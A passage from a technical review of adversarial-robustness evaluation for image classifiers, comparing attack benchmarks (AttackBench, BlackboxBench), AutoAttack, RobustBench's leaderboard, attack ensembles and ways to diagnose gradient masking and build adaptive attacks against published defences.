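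C&W did reasonably well even with its reduced budget. AdvLib's version scored 94.4 under ℓ2 on that adversarially trained network but averaged about 82 over all five models.

### Why success at any distance says little

AttackBench also reports how often an attack succeeds with no limit on ε. Almost any working attack, including FGSM, gets close to 100% because it can keep enlarging the perturbation until the image is unrecognisable. DeepFool succeeded on 98.3% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞, but its AttackBench score was only 46.8.

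A success rate well below 100% usually indicates a fault in the code or in how the tester applied it. The Brendel-Bethge attack from the Foolbox library succeeded on 42.9% of CIFAR-10 images under ℓ∞ and had one of the lowest scores. On the undefended network, it succeeded on 7.7% of images, using 751 forward passes but only 17 backward passes per image. It probably used up its budget looking for the misclassified image it needs to start from. On the model with calibrated confidence, where it made 634 backward passes, it succeeded on 92% of images and scored 90.7. Its low average is therefore due more to this version's starting procedure than to the attack itself.

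Scores mean little for implementations with low success rates, so a tester should check the success rate first. On the undefended network, TorchAttacks' version of APGD made one forward pass and no backward passes, and was counted as succeeding on 5.2% of images, presumably those the network already got wrong. By the formula, its score should be about zero, but the results list it as 66.

### When the library changes the result

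Under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9 with its original code and about 26 with the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART). Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to the number of random starts, which is one by default in the original and five in ART. The extra starts use up passes at each ε, so the search ends before it reaches the smaller values. At 200 passes per start, for example, five starts take 1,000 passes, so the attack can try only two values of ε instead of ten.

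This makes ART's default a poor choice for measuring distances with 2,000 passes, but it doesn't show that the attack is weak at a fixed ε, where more starts can help. The gap between ART's APGD and the original also depends on the model. Under ℓ2, ART's version scored 95.8 on the undefended CIFAR-10 network, close to the original's 97.9, but 54.3 on the adversarially trained network with data augmentation, where the original scored 96.0. This is probably because the first start usually succeeds on an undefended network, so the attack rarely needs the others.

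*Evaluating the Evaluators* gives AdvLib credit for the score of 90.9, but the results for individual models put AdvLib's ℓ1 average at about 81.

A second large difference, between two versions of APGD, is harder to explain. On ImageNet, the original scored 36.2 under ℓ2 and 39.1 under ℓ∞, while AdvLib's version scored 95.9 and 97.0. Cinà and colleagues note that the original used cross-entropy and AdvLib's used the DLR loss. The loss alone probably can't explain a gap of almost 60 points, because Foolbox's BIM also uses cross-entropy and scored 97.3 and 98.0 on the same models. The original APGD also beat AdvLib's version under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

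The original FAB code and ART's C&W use more backward passes than they need. They compute the gradients of two logits separately and then subtract them, which takes two passes, while computing the gradient of the difference takes only one.

Other implementations crash or are incomplete. The original Brendel-Bethge code crashes if any image in the batch lacks a misclassified starting point, and Foolbox's ℓ0 version of FMN crashes during projection. TorchAttacks' ℓ1 version of FAB is missing the code for one step.

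Most of the highest-scoring versions came from AdvLib, Foolbox and the inventors' own code, but no library is best for everything. Under ℓ2, AdvLib's PGD scored 29.4 on the adversarially trained network with data augmentation, while TorchAttacks' PGD scored 94.9. Choosing a particular implementation is therefore safer than trusting a whole library.

### What the best attacks have in common

Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient or use only its sign, so the gradient's size doesn't affect the length of the step. Many also shorten their steps as they proceed, and none of the attacks that ranked first under any norm uses a fixed step size. Fewer of the leading attacks use Adam or momentum.

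Cinà and colleagues compared complete attacks and did not remove one feature at a time, so we can't tell from these patterns how much each feature helps. A shrinking step is not essential for a high score, since BIM has a fixed step size and still scored 94.6 under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10.

### What AttackBench leaves out

The benchmark covers only untargeted, gradient-based attacks, so it can't rank black-box attacks or show which attack is best at making the classifier predict a chosen class. It also tests attacks one at a time, although a weaker attack may succeed on images where a stronger one fails.

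The ranking may not hold for a test at a single ε. The score covers the whole accuracy curve, so an attack can gain points at values of ε that the test doesn't use. Fixed-budget attacks also have to divide their 2,000 passes among ten values of ε, whereas a test at only 8/255 can use all of them at that value. The ranking might also change with a much smaller or larger limit on passes.

The AAAI paper, its longer version and the AttackBench website all report 815 experiments in total. However, the papers list only 102 implementations on five CIFAR-10 models (510 experiments) and 35 on four ImageNet models (140 experiments), which leaves 165 unexplained. The discrepancy doesn't alter the listed scores, but it makes the benchmark's full size unclear.

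Testers can use the same procedure on their own models. *AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, provides it as a Python package that also includes a newer attack, SuperDeepFool. Version 1.0.9 doesn't list σ-zero, the best ℓ0 attack, so testers would have to add it separately.

### BlackboxBench: attacks without the target's gradients

BlackboxBench, by Zheng and colleagues, is a similar benchmark for black-box attacks. It includes 16 score-based, 13 decision-based and 30 transfer attacks. Zheng and colleagues rebuilt them from interchangeable parts, such as those that determine how an attack starts or chooses its next change. This reduces accidental differences in the code and lets users combine parts of different attacks.

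The benchmark covers CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits on the perturbation, and targeted and untargeted attacks. Each evaluation runs one attack on one model with one combination of settings. The benchmark includes 988 evaluations of score-based attacks, 630 of decision-based attacks and 13,332 of transfer attacks, which need many pairs of surrogate and target models. For attacks that query the target, it reports the success rate and the mean and median number of queries.

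The ImageNet tests use 1,000 images, one from each class. To check whether this is enough, Zheng and colleagues repeated the tests on five random sets of images. The ranking stayed the same and the average results changed little, although the number of queries needed varied greatly between images.

### Score-based and decision-based results

MCG and PRGF, which use a surrogate model, were the best score-based attacks. Square Attack was the best random-search attack, and SignHunter was the best at estimating gradients without a surrogate.

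The lead of the surrogate-based attacks depends on the budget. At ε = 1/255, MCG and Square Attack each succeeded on 31% of images, and no other score-based attack did better. This tie contradicts Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that MCG, PRGF and two other surrogate-based attacks beat the rest at every budget. At 32/255, NES succeeded on 79% of images and every other attack succeeded on all of them, so success rate doesn't separate most of the attacks, although query counts can still do so.

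Among the decision-based attacks on a ResNet-50, CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest mean number of queries in all four combinations of norm and goal. It uses a surrogate model to estimate the target model's gradient, then adapts its sampling and step size as it runs. RayS, which needs no surrogate, was the best random search attack. OPT and Sign-OPT still produced large perturbations after many queries.

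Results on a ResNet-50 may understate how many queries attacks need on newer networks. Most attacks needed more queries relative to their success rate on a vision transformer or a ConvNeXt than on a ResNet-50 or VGG-19. Zheng and colleagues divide the mean number of queries by the success rate, which can mislead if the mean leaves out failures. Suppose an attack always fools one model, with a mean of 1,000 queries, and fools another half the time, with a mean of 400 when it succeeds. The ratios are 1,000 and 800, so the second model appears easier to attack even though half the attacks on it fail.

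### Transfer results and the problem of equal iterations

Under both norms, the best untargeted transfer attack was SIA, which applies many transformations to an image before computing gradients. The best targeted attack was Bayesian Attack, which fine-tunes the surrogate and samples several variants of it.

Zheng and colleagues also tested 98 pairs of transfer attacks in the untargeted ℓ∞ setting. Pairs that included SIA succeeded 75.1% of the time on average. The best pair combined SIA with averaging the logits of several surrogates and succeeded 78.5% of the time. Replacing the averaging with CWA, a more complicated way to use several surrogates, gave 77.1%.

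Giving every transfer attack the same number of iterations favors some over others. Most attacks levelled off at about 50 iterations, but MI-FGSM and several other momentum attacks did best at 10 and then got worse, probably because old gradients build up and push the image in the wrong direction. With smaller steps, MI-FGSM at 50 iterations came close to or beat its best result at 10. Comparing all attacks at 50 iterations with the same step size would therefore underrate momentum.

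The perturbation budget also affects the ranking. FIA and three other attacks designed to change what the image appears to contain did very well at large budgets, but their performance dropped more than that of the others when ε was small. In an example from Zheng and colleagues that uses a photograph of a dam, these attacks left the model's attention on the dam at ε = 0.01, while another attack had already changed the label to the similar class "groyne". At ε = 0.04, they drew attention away from the dam.

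AttackBench gives attacks an equal number of passes, but BlackboxBench limits transfer attacks by iterations instead. The iteration limit favours attacks like VMI-FGSM that compute many gradients per iteration. Bayesian Attack also has to fine-tune its surrogate first, and the query counts for MCG and CISA leave out the work of obtaining a surrogate. The benchmark doesn't cover attacks from 2024 onwards, such as GuidedRay and OPS.

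## Combining attacks into one robustness test

AttackBench ranks attacks one at a time, but a tester can run several and keep the best result for each image. Suppose two attacks look for the smallest perturbation that changes the label of each of four images, with sizes in brightness levels:

| | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Image 2 | 9 | 7 | 7 |
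| Image 3 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Image 4 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| Accuracy at a budget of 8 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

Each attack alone reduces accuracy to 50%, but together they reduce it to 25%. Since every adversarial example they found is real, the true robust accuracy is at most 25%. A third attack could lower this figure but not raise it. Averaging the two results would give 50%, which overstates the model's robustness because a real attacker can try both. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the faults that Carlini found in DeepSec.

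Combining attacks helps when they fail on different images. If attack B had fooled the model only on images where attack A also did, running it would have taken more computation without lowering accuracy below 50%.

### AutoAttack's four members

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein assembled in 2020, runs four attacks in a fixed order. The tester chooses only the norm and ε. The pass counts below come from *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024).

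| Order | Attack | Settings | Passes per image, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD with cross-entropy | one run of 100 iterations | 200 |
| 2 | APGD with targeted DLR | 100 iterations for each of nine classes | 1,800 |
| 3 | FAB, targeted | 100 iterations for each of nine classes | 2,727 |
| 4 | Square Attack | one run of 5,000 queries | 5,000 |

The test combines attacks that work in different ways. APGD increases the classifier's loss while keeping the perturbation within the budget, FAB searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack makes random changes to the image and uses only the classifier's output scores.

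Each attack runs only on the images on which the earlier ones failed. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, for example, classifies 8,714 of the 10,000 test images correctly. The first attack fooled it on 4,239 of them, using 200 passes for each. The other three, with up to 9,527 passes per image, fooled it on only 71 more.

An image that no attack fools takes all 9,727 passes, so robust models need more passes to test. If the first attack fools a model on 90% of images and later attacks fail on the rest, the average is about 1,150 passes per image. If the first attack succeeds on only 30%, the average is about 6,870. Scionis and colleagues measured pass counts that fit this pattern. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack used 192 passes on a model that it reduced to 0% accuracy, 3,244 on one that kept 32.2% and 6,691 on one that kept 67.8%. Their highest figure, the 7,566 passes mentioned earlier, therefore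 seems to be an average over one model's images rather than the maximum for a single image.

### Re-evaluating published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent defence papers, 43 trained for ℓ∞ and six for ℓ2. On 48 of them it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. For the remaining model, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, but the original paper had used 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or up to 72,000 passes per image.

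The table shows five of these models. The first three results are for ε = 8/255, the fourth for 0.031 and the last for 0.3.

| Defence and dataset | Reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Bilateral Adversarial Training, CIFAR-10 | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
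| Jacobian regularisation, CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 89.62% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |

On the first model, any of the three white-box attacks alone would have done almost as well as the full AutoAttack ensemble. The results on the other models show why one attack is not enough. FAB was the best single attack on Bilateral Adversarial Training, but it did not lower the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All, which stayed at 79.28%. Square Attack was the weakest of the four attacks on three of these models and the strongest on the other two.

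Targeted DLR was the most dependable of the four attacks. It was never more than 12 points behind the best attack on any model, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on some model.

Croce and Hein also tested six randomized models, three of them at two budgets. All nine results were lower than the original papers had reported, seven of them by more than 10 points. For three of the models they left out FAB, because its images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can undo the misclassification.

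AutoAttack is intended as a minimum test for a new defence, not a definitive one. Adding more attacks of the same kind seems to improve the success rate little. *AutoAttack+*, a larger version, also runs the untargeted forms of DLR and FAB. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that, compared with AutoAttack, it raised the success rate on one ImageNet model by only 0.08% and took over five times as much computation.

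Some testers instead leave attacks out. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB on the grounds that it poses no threat to the models the paper evaluates. That is reasonable for models like the first in the table, but omitting FAB from a test of Bilateral Adversarial Training would remove the strongest attack on that model.

### RobustBench's rules and leaderboard

*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of adversarial robustness. It uses AutoAttack for its ℓ2 and ℓ∞ rankings, and Croce and colleagues accept only models on which they expect AutoAttack to work:

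- The model's gradient with respect to the image must not be zero in general. Rounding the input to a few levels, for example, would leave a gradient attack with nothing to follow.
- The model must always give the same output for the same image. Otherwise its robust accuracy would vary from run to run.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop while it classifies, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive.

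These rules exclude some defences that may be good. Croce and colleagues accept this bias because they know of no standard test that works well on such models. Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained weights, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves. (They may temporarily list a model without its weights, marked as unverified.)

The leaderboard shows AutoAttack's result next to the lowest accuracy that any known attack has achieved, and it ranks models by the second figure. These were the leaders as of 22 May 2026, according to Croce and colleagues' description of the RobustBench software:

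| Dataset and budget | Leading model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | Wang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | MIMIR, Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |

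Bartoldson and colleagues trained their model on 300 million synthetic images. For comparison, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 2017 has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The leaderboard's CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ list has no models from after 2024, so it may be missing better ones.

MeanSparse, second on that list, shows why the extra column matters. It adds an operation to Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, an apparent improvement of 1.6 points. But APGD, using a substitute for that operation when computing gradients, reduced accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the network without MeanSparse. RobustBench does not mark this model's AutoAttack result as potentially unreliable.

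AutoAttack prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the white-box attacks. Croce and colleagues added the warning after evaluating the k-Winners-Take-All defense, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the white-box attacks. Running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy further, from 18.50% to 7.40%. Because the warning depends on Square Attack, it does not appear if all four attacks have trouble with the same part of a model.

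### MALT: choosing better target classes

AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits. Each ImageNet image has 999 wrong classes, and the easiest one to reach may not be among those nine. Melamed and colleagues choose the targets with DeepFool's linear estimate, which divides the gap between two logits by the length of the difference between their gradients.

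Suppose class A's logit is 2 below that of the true class, and the gap closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance. Class B's logit is 3 below, but its gap closes at a rate of 3. AutoAttack would try class A first because its gap is smaller. MALT would start with class B because dividing each gap by its rate gives an estimated distance of 1 for B and 2 for A.

MALT (Mesoscopic Almost Linearity Targeting) works as follows:

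1. Take the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits.
2. Compute the gradient for each and estimate the distance to its boundary.
3. Run APGD with the targeted DLR loss on the nine classes with the smallest estimates, stopping at the first success.

This takes at most 1,900 passes, about a fifth of AutoAttack's 9,727. Melamed and colleagues show an image on which AutoAttack failed but APGD succeeded by targeting the class with the 52nd-highest logit. Considering all the ImageNet classes in the first step didn't improve the result on the one model they tried.

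In ℓ∞ tests on four CIFAR-100 and five ImageNet models from RobustBench, MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack did. It was about five times as fast on ImageNet and 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack finishes more images early. Robust accuracy was only 0 to 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT than under AutoAttack.

The RobustBench leaderboard partly confirms these gains. As of 3 April 2026, it listed MALT's results as the lowest known accuracies for two CIFAR-100 models: 42.66% instead of 42.67%, and 38.77% instead of 38.83%. For a third model, it still listed AutoAttack's 36.88%, although Melamed and colleagues reported 36.81%.

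Speed is therefore the reason to use MALT, mainly on datasets with many classes. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so MALT would attack the same ones as AutoAttack in a different order. MALT also saves time by leaving out FAB and Square Attack, which is safe only if gradient-based attacks work well on the model. On k-Winners-Take-All, targeted DLR alone left accuracy almost 14 points higher than AutoAttack did, and choosing better targets would probably not have closed that gap.

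### Dividing a fixed number of passes among attacks

Croce and Hein chose AutoAttack's attacks by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) instead used an algorithm to choose from those attacks at a single ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis and colleagues used minimum-norm attacks so that one run measures accuracy at every ε.

They first ran each attack on 17 robust models for up to 1,000 passes per image and recorded the best distance after every ten. Restarts and runs aimed at particular classes counted as separate candidates. With these records they could work out the result of any division of passes without running the attacks again. The algorithm then built the ensemble greedily:

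1. Start with no passes for any attack.
2. For each attack, consider raising its allowance to a higher multiple of 100 passes, up to 1,000.
3. Calculate how much each increase would raise the ensemble's average optimality score, the AttackBench measure of closeness to the smallest known perturbations.
4. Divide that gain by the number of added passes and make the increase with the best ratio.
5. Repeat until the passes run out or nothing improves the score.

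If one increase would add 4 points for 200 passes and another would add 5 points for 500, the algorithm picks the first because it adds more points per pass. It then recalculates the gain from the second, which may now be much smaller if the two attacks succeed on the same images. This greedy method isn't guaranteed to find the best division of passes among the attacks.

The paper gives ensembles for 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes per image. Each larger ensemble contains the smaller ones, so a tester can start with 4,000 passes and continue later. Under ℓ0, σ-zero receives 3,200 of the first 4,000 passes. Under ℓ1, the two versions of APGD_min together receive 2,900, and most of the rest goes to PDPGD.

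Scionis and colleagues tested the ensembles on 13 other models, using 1,000 images for each. The table compares the 12,000-pass ensembles with AutoAttack. AutoAttack's average scores are calculated from the paper's results for individual models.

| | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on which the ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack over the whole curve | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
| Average optimality score, ensemble | 98.9 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
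| Average optimality score, AutoAttack | 97.8 | 97.1 | 99.2 |
| Models on which it matches or beats AutoAttack at the standard ε | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Average accuracy left at the standard ε, compared with AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |
| AutoAttack's passes per image at the standard ε | 219 to 3,682 | 372 to 7,006 | 192 to 6,691 |

The whole-curve comparison is a little unfair to AutoAttack for two reasons. AutoAttack doesn't measure distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and joined the results with straight lines. Where the true curve dips below the line between two points, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. The best known distances also come from the same pool of attacks as the ensembles.

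AutoAttack is the better choice at the standard ε under ℓ∞. Its lead over the ensemble is only 0.2 points, or two images in 1,000, but it used about 5,100 passes per image on average, less than half as many as the ensemble. Under ℓ2, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 models even with 4,000 passes. On one ImageNet model, it reduced accuracy to 16.8%, compared with 20.3% for AutoAttack.

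More passes can only lower a model's curve, so testers can sometimes stop early. If a new model's curve after 4,000 passes is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, it will still be below it after 12,000 passes of its own. Scionis and colleagues show one such pair of models under ℓ∞, where a tester could reject the weaker one with a third of the computation.

The ensembles contain only white-box attacks that follow gradients, and no gradient-free attack such as Square Attack. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the results unreliable for models that mask their gradients.

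### Why defences change rank with ε

Two models can swap places as ε grows if their smallest adversarial perturbations are spread out differently. Suppose the sizes for four images, in brightness levels, are:

| | Smallest perturbations | Accuracy at 2 | Accuracy at 8 | Accuracy at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9, 9, 10, 11 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Model B | 3, 6, 14, 16 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

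Model A is better at a budget of 8, and model B is better at 12. Both results are valid, but a leaderboard that uses a budget of 8 would show only the first.

When Scionis and colleagues ranked ten ImageNet models with AutoAttack at ten ℓ∞ budgets, every model moved by at least two places, in addition to the ℓ2 changes described earlier. This is probably less of a problem for the standard ranking than it seems, because only one pair of models changed order above the standard ℓ∞ budget, so most of the movement must happen below it. As ε approaches zero, the ranking becomes one of clean accuracy, which need not match a ranking of robustness.

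The choice of norm affects the ranking more. Scionis and colleagues also ranked models by the area under the whole curve, as a percentage of the area for a hypothetical model that is as robust on each image as the best real model for that image. The CIFAR-10 model that came first under ℓ∞ was 13th of 20 under ℓ0, 14th under ℓ1 and 16th under ℓ2. A model trained for ℓ1 came first under that norm and 16th under ℓ∞.

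Using the area avoids picking a single ε, but giving every budget up to the largest the same weight is also a choice. A tester who cares only about changes that people can't see may not want resistance to very large changes to raise a model's score.

A budget can also be too large to distinguish between models. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on several qualities, found that nearly all models without adversarial training scored below 10% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it used a weaker test for its main comparison.

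### The case for one fixed standard

Fixing the attack and ε prevents both the inventors of a defence and their critics from picking conditions that suit them. Before AutoAttack, authors usually chose and tuned their own attacks, and 48 of the 49 results that Croce and Hein checked were too high. A fixed test also lets readers compare a new model with dozens of older ones without rerunning anything. RobustBench's organisers point out that attacks adapted to each defence take a lot of time and can't be standardised.

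The drawback is that people can design defences, deliberately or not, that do well on AutoAttack but badly on other attacks. MeanSparse's robust accuracy drops from 75.28% on AutoAttack to 73.10% under another attack, which shows that a small apparent gain can come from the choice of test rather than from better robustness. RobustBench limits this problem by accepting results from other attacks, but only if someone runs them.

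Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if a standardised attack without settings to tune consistently beats it on many models with a similar amount of computation. The ensembles from *Adversarial Frontiers* don't meet that condition under ℓ∞, but the 4,000-pass version comes close under ℓ2. Until AutoAttack is replaced, it makes sense to report its result at the usual ε for comparison with other papers, and to add a curve from minimum-norm attacks for readers interested in a different ε.

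## Telling a robust model from a failed attack

If an attack leaves a model with 60% accuracy, the images the model still classifies correctly may have no adversarial example within the budget, or the attack may have failed to find one. Scionis and colleagues point out that AutoAttack's result alone doesn't show which is the case, so a tester also has to check how the attacks behaved.

### Three ways to lose the gradient

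*Obfuscated gradients* are a kind of gradient masking that follows from a defence's design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three types:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, either because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or because the computation is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence randomly changes the image or the network.
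- Vanishing or exploding gradients occur when a defence passes the image through many rounds of computation, so that the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows too large to use.

Each type has a published remedy. Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA) deals with shattered gradients. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 0.25 before classifying the image. Values of 0.36 and 0.361 both become 0.25, so the loss doesn't change and the gradient is zero. BPDA keeps the rounding in the forward pass but skips it in the backward pass, so the attack gets the classifier's gradient at the rounded image. If that gradient shows that a higher value would increase the loss, the attack raises 0.36 to 0.376, which the defence rounds to 0.5, so a change of 0.016 in the image changes the classifier's input by 0.25.

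BPDA can handle any troublesome layer by keeping it in the forward pass and replacing it with a similar differentiable function in the backward pass. Using the substitute in both passes was completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another. Because BPDA's gradients are approximate, the attack often needs more steps.

Against randomised defences, Expectation over Transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random draws. If four draws give gradients of 0.3, −0.5, 0.4 and 0.2 for one pixel value, an attack that uses only the second draw moves the value the wrong way. The average, 0.1, has the right sign.

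The third remedy, reparameterisation, works on defences that run an optimisation loop to "clean" the image before classifying it. The attacker searches only among images that the loop would leave unchanged, and so doesn't need to compute a gradient through the loop.

The paper tested these remedies on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The attacks broke six of them completely, leaving 0% to 9% accuracy when the defence was used alone, and one partially, leaving 55%. The other two defences used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031, and the other kept 15% at ε = 0.015.

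### Four checks on an attack

A tester can look for masked gradients without knowing how the defence works, using checks from *Obfuscated Gradients* and the 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues.

1. Success should reach 100% as ε grows. At ε = 1 the attacker can replace the whole image, so every classifier has an accuracy of zero against a perfect attack. If accuracy levels off above zero, the attack is stuck.
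2. More steps should not hurt. If success falls, the code is probably returning the last point instead of the best one. If doubling the steps raises success, the attack had not converged and the first result was too favourable to the model.
3. Repeated steps should beat FGSM. If they don't, the longer attack may be stuck at a local maximum of the loss, or its steps may be too small to use the budget.
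4. White-box attacks should beat black-box attacks, because they have all the same information and more. If they don't, the gradients are probably misleading. The tester should compare results image by image, since there should be very few images on which only the black-box attack succeeds.

The first check would have exposed a problem in one published test. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes a defence built from generative models. The defence's accuracy on MNIST stayed above zero even at ε = 0.5, which is enough to turn every digit flat grey.

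The fourth check depends on the black-box attack being strong enough. Carlini and colleagues warn that gradient-free attacks do poorly on randomised models. Transfer attacks are weaker still. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can't disprove a claim of less than about 50% robust accuracy.

### A worked diagnosis

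The results in this table are invented. The model is a CIFAR-10 classifier, and PGD starts from the original image, without a random start.

| Attack | ε | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| FGSM | 8/255 | 63% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 50 steps | 8/255 | 52% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 8/255 | 52% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 16/255 | 44% |
| PGD, cross-entropy, 100 steps | 1 | 41% |
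| Square Attack | 8/255 | 35% |

PGD succeeds more often than FGSM, and doubling its steps doesn't change its success rate, so a longer run is unlikely to help. But PGD still fails on 41% of images at ε = 1, a limit large enough to turn any image into any other, and Square Attack succeeds more often than PGD at 8/255. The model therefore has adversarial examples that PGD can't find.

The tester next looks at the images on which PGD failed at ε = 1. Suppose the model gives the same scores each time it is run on one of them, which rules out randomness, and the cross-entropy gradient is exactly zero. If the logits are also very large, the zero gradient probably comes from the rounding problem that affected defensive distillation. The tester switches to the margin loss, and PGD now leaves 28% accuracy at 8/255 and 0% at ε = 1. The attack now passes all four checks, and the model's robust accuracy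 is at most 28%, not 52%.

Passing the checks doesn't prove that 28% is the true figure. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers have come to treat the published warning signs as a sufficient test, although some obfuscated gradients don't trigger them.

Failing a check isn't always serious, either. On Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, Square Attack did about two points better than APGD, a result that fails the fourth check. But the best white-box attack at the same ε did slightly better than Square Attack, so the network's robustness was largely real.

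### Automatic indicators of failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned checks like these into six measurements that software can make during a test.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% on average at random points very close to the image | EOT |
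| Silent success | The attack found an error along the way but ended on a correctly classified image | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still brought at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The image fools the surrogate but not the defended model | Attack the whole defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on ε | Change the loss |

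The tester checks the first two indicators on a small sample before running the full attack, because bad gradients would waste the rest of the computation. The last indicator also needs only a few images.

Pintor and colleagues re-ran the tests of seven defences whose weaknesses were mostly known already, using 100 images for each. The "original" column shows accuracy under an attack like the one in the defence's own paper, and the "repaired" column shows accuracy after they fixed the attack's faults.

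| Defence | Main faults in the original test | Original | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Gradients rounded to zero | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | Erratic loss, last point returned | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | Randomness, last point returned | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble Diversity | Only 10 steps | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
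| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Gradients not rescaled | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Attack ignored the compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Gradients not rescaled, search stuck in the "reject" class | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

On four of the defences, the better of the two APGD runs came within two points of the repaired attack. It did much worse on the other three, where the obstacle was randomness, an erratic loss or a step with no derivative. Changing the loss or step size doesn't remove those obstacles. As a control, Pintor and colleagues used ordinary PGD to attack an undefended network and an adversarially trained one. Accuracy was 0% for the undefended network and 48% for the adversarially trained one, and no indicator triggered for either.

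Pintor and colleagues then ran APGD on six more recent robust models, five of them from RobustBench. For each model, the unconstrained attack failed on two to ten of the ten images tested. They call all six evaluations unreliable, which seems too strong for most of them. They don't report a repaired attack that lowers any model's accuracy, and an attack can fail at a huge ε but still find most adversarial examples at 8/255. A failed check is a good reason to try another loss, particularly on the model that kept 90% accuracy, where the unconstrained attack failed on all ten images.

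### Attacks adapted to the defence

An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence, using knowledge of how that defence works. By 2020 nearly all new defence papers tested against one, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they examined from leading conferences, using only known techniques. Many papers had reused an adaptive attack from an older defence without adapting it to the new one.

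One of the thirteen, The Odds are Odd, proposes detecting adversarial images by adding random noise and measuring how the logits change. This works against standard attacks. PGD raises the wrong class's score as far as it can, so its images have unusually high confidence, which the noise lowers. C&W stops just past the decision boundary, so noise easily changes the label. More steps or restarts wouldn't help either attack avoid detection, because neither is designed to produce images that respond to noise as clean images do.

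Tramèr and colleagues instead picked an ordinary image of another class and used PGD to copy its logits, by minimising

‖z(x') − z(x_t)‖²

where x_t is the ordinary image. The altered image then has a normal level of confidence in the wrong class. At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the defence's authors had claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its images, or 10% in a version with ten sources of noise. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged this objective over the noise, the detector caught none.

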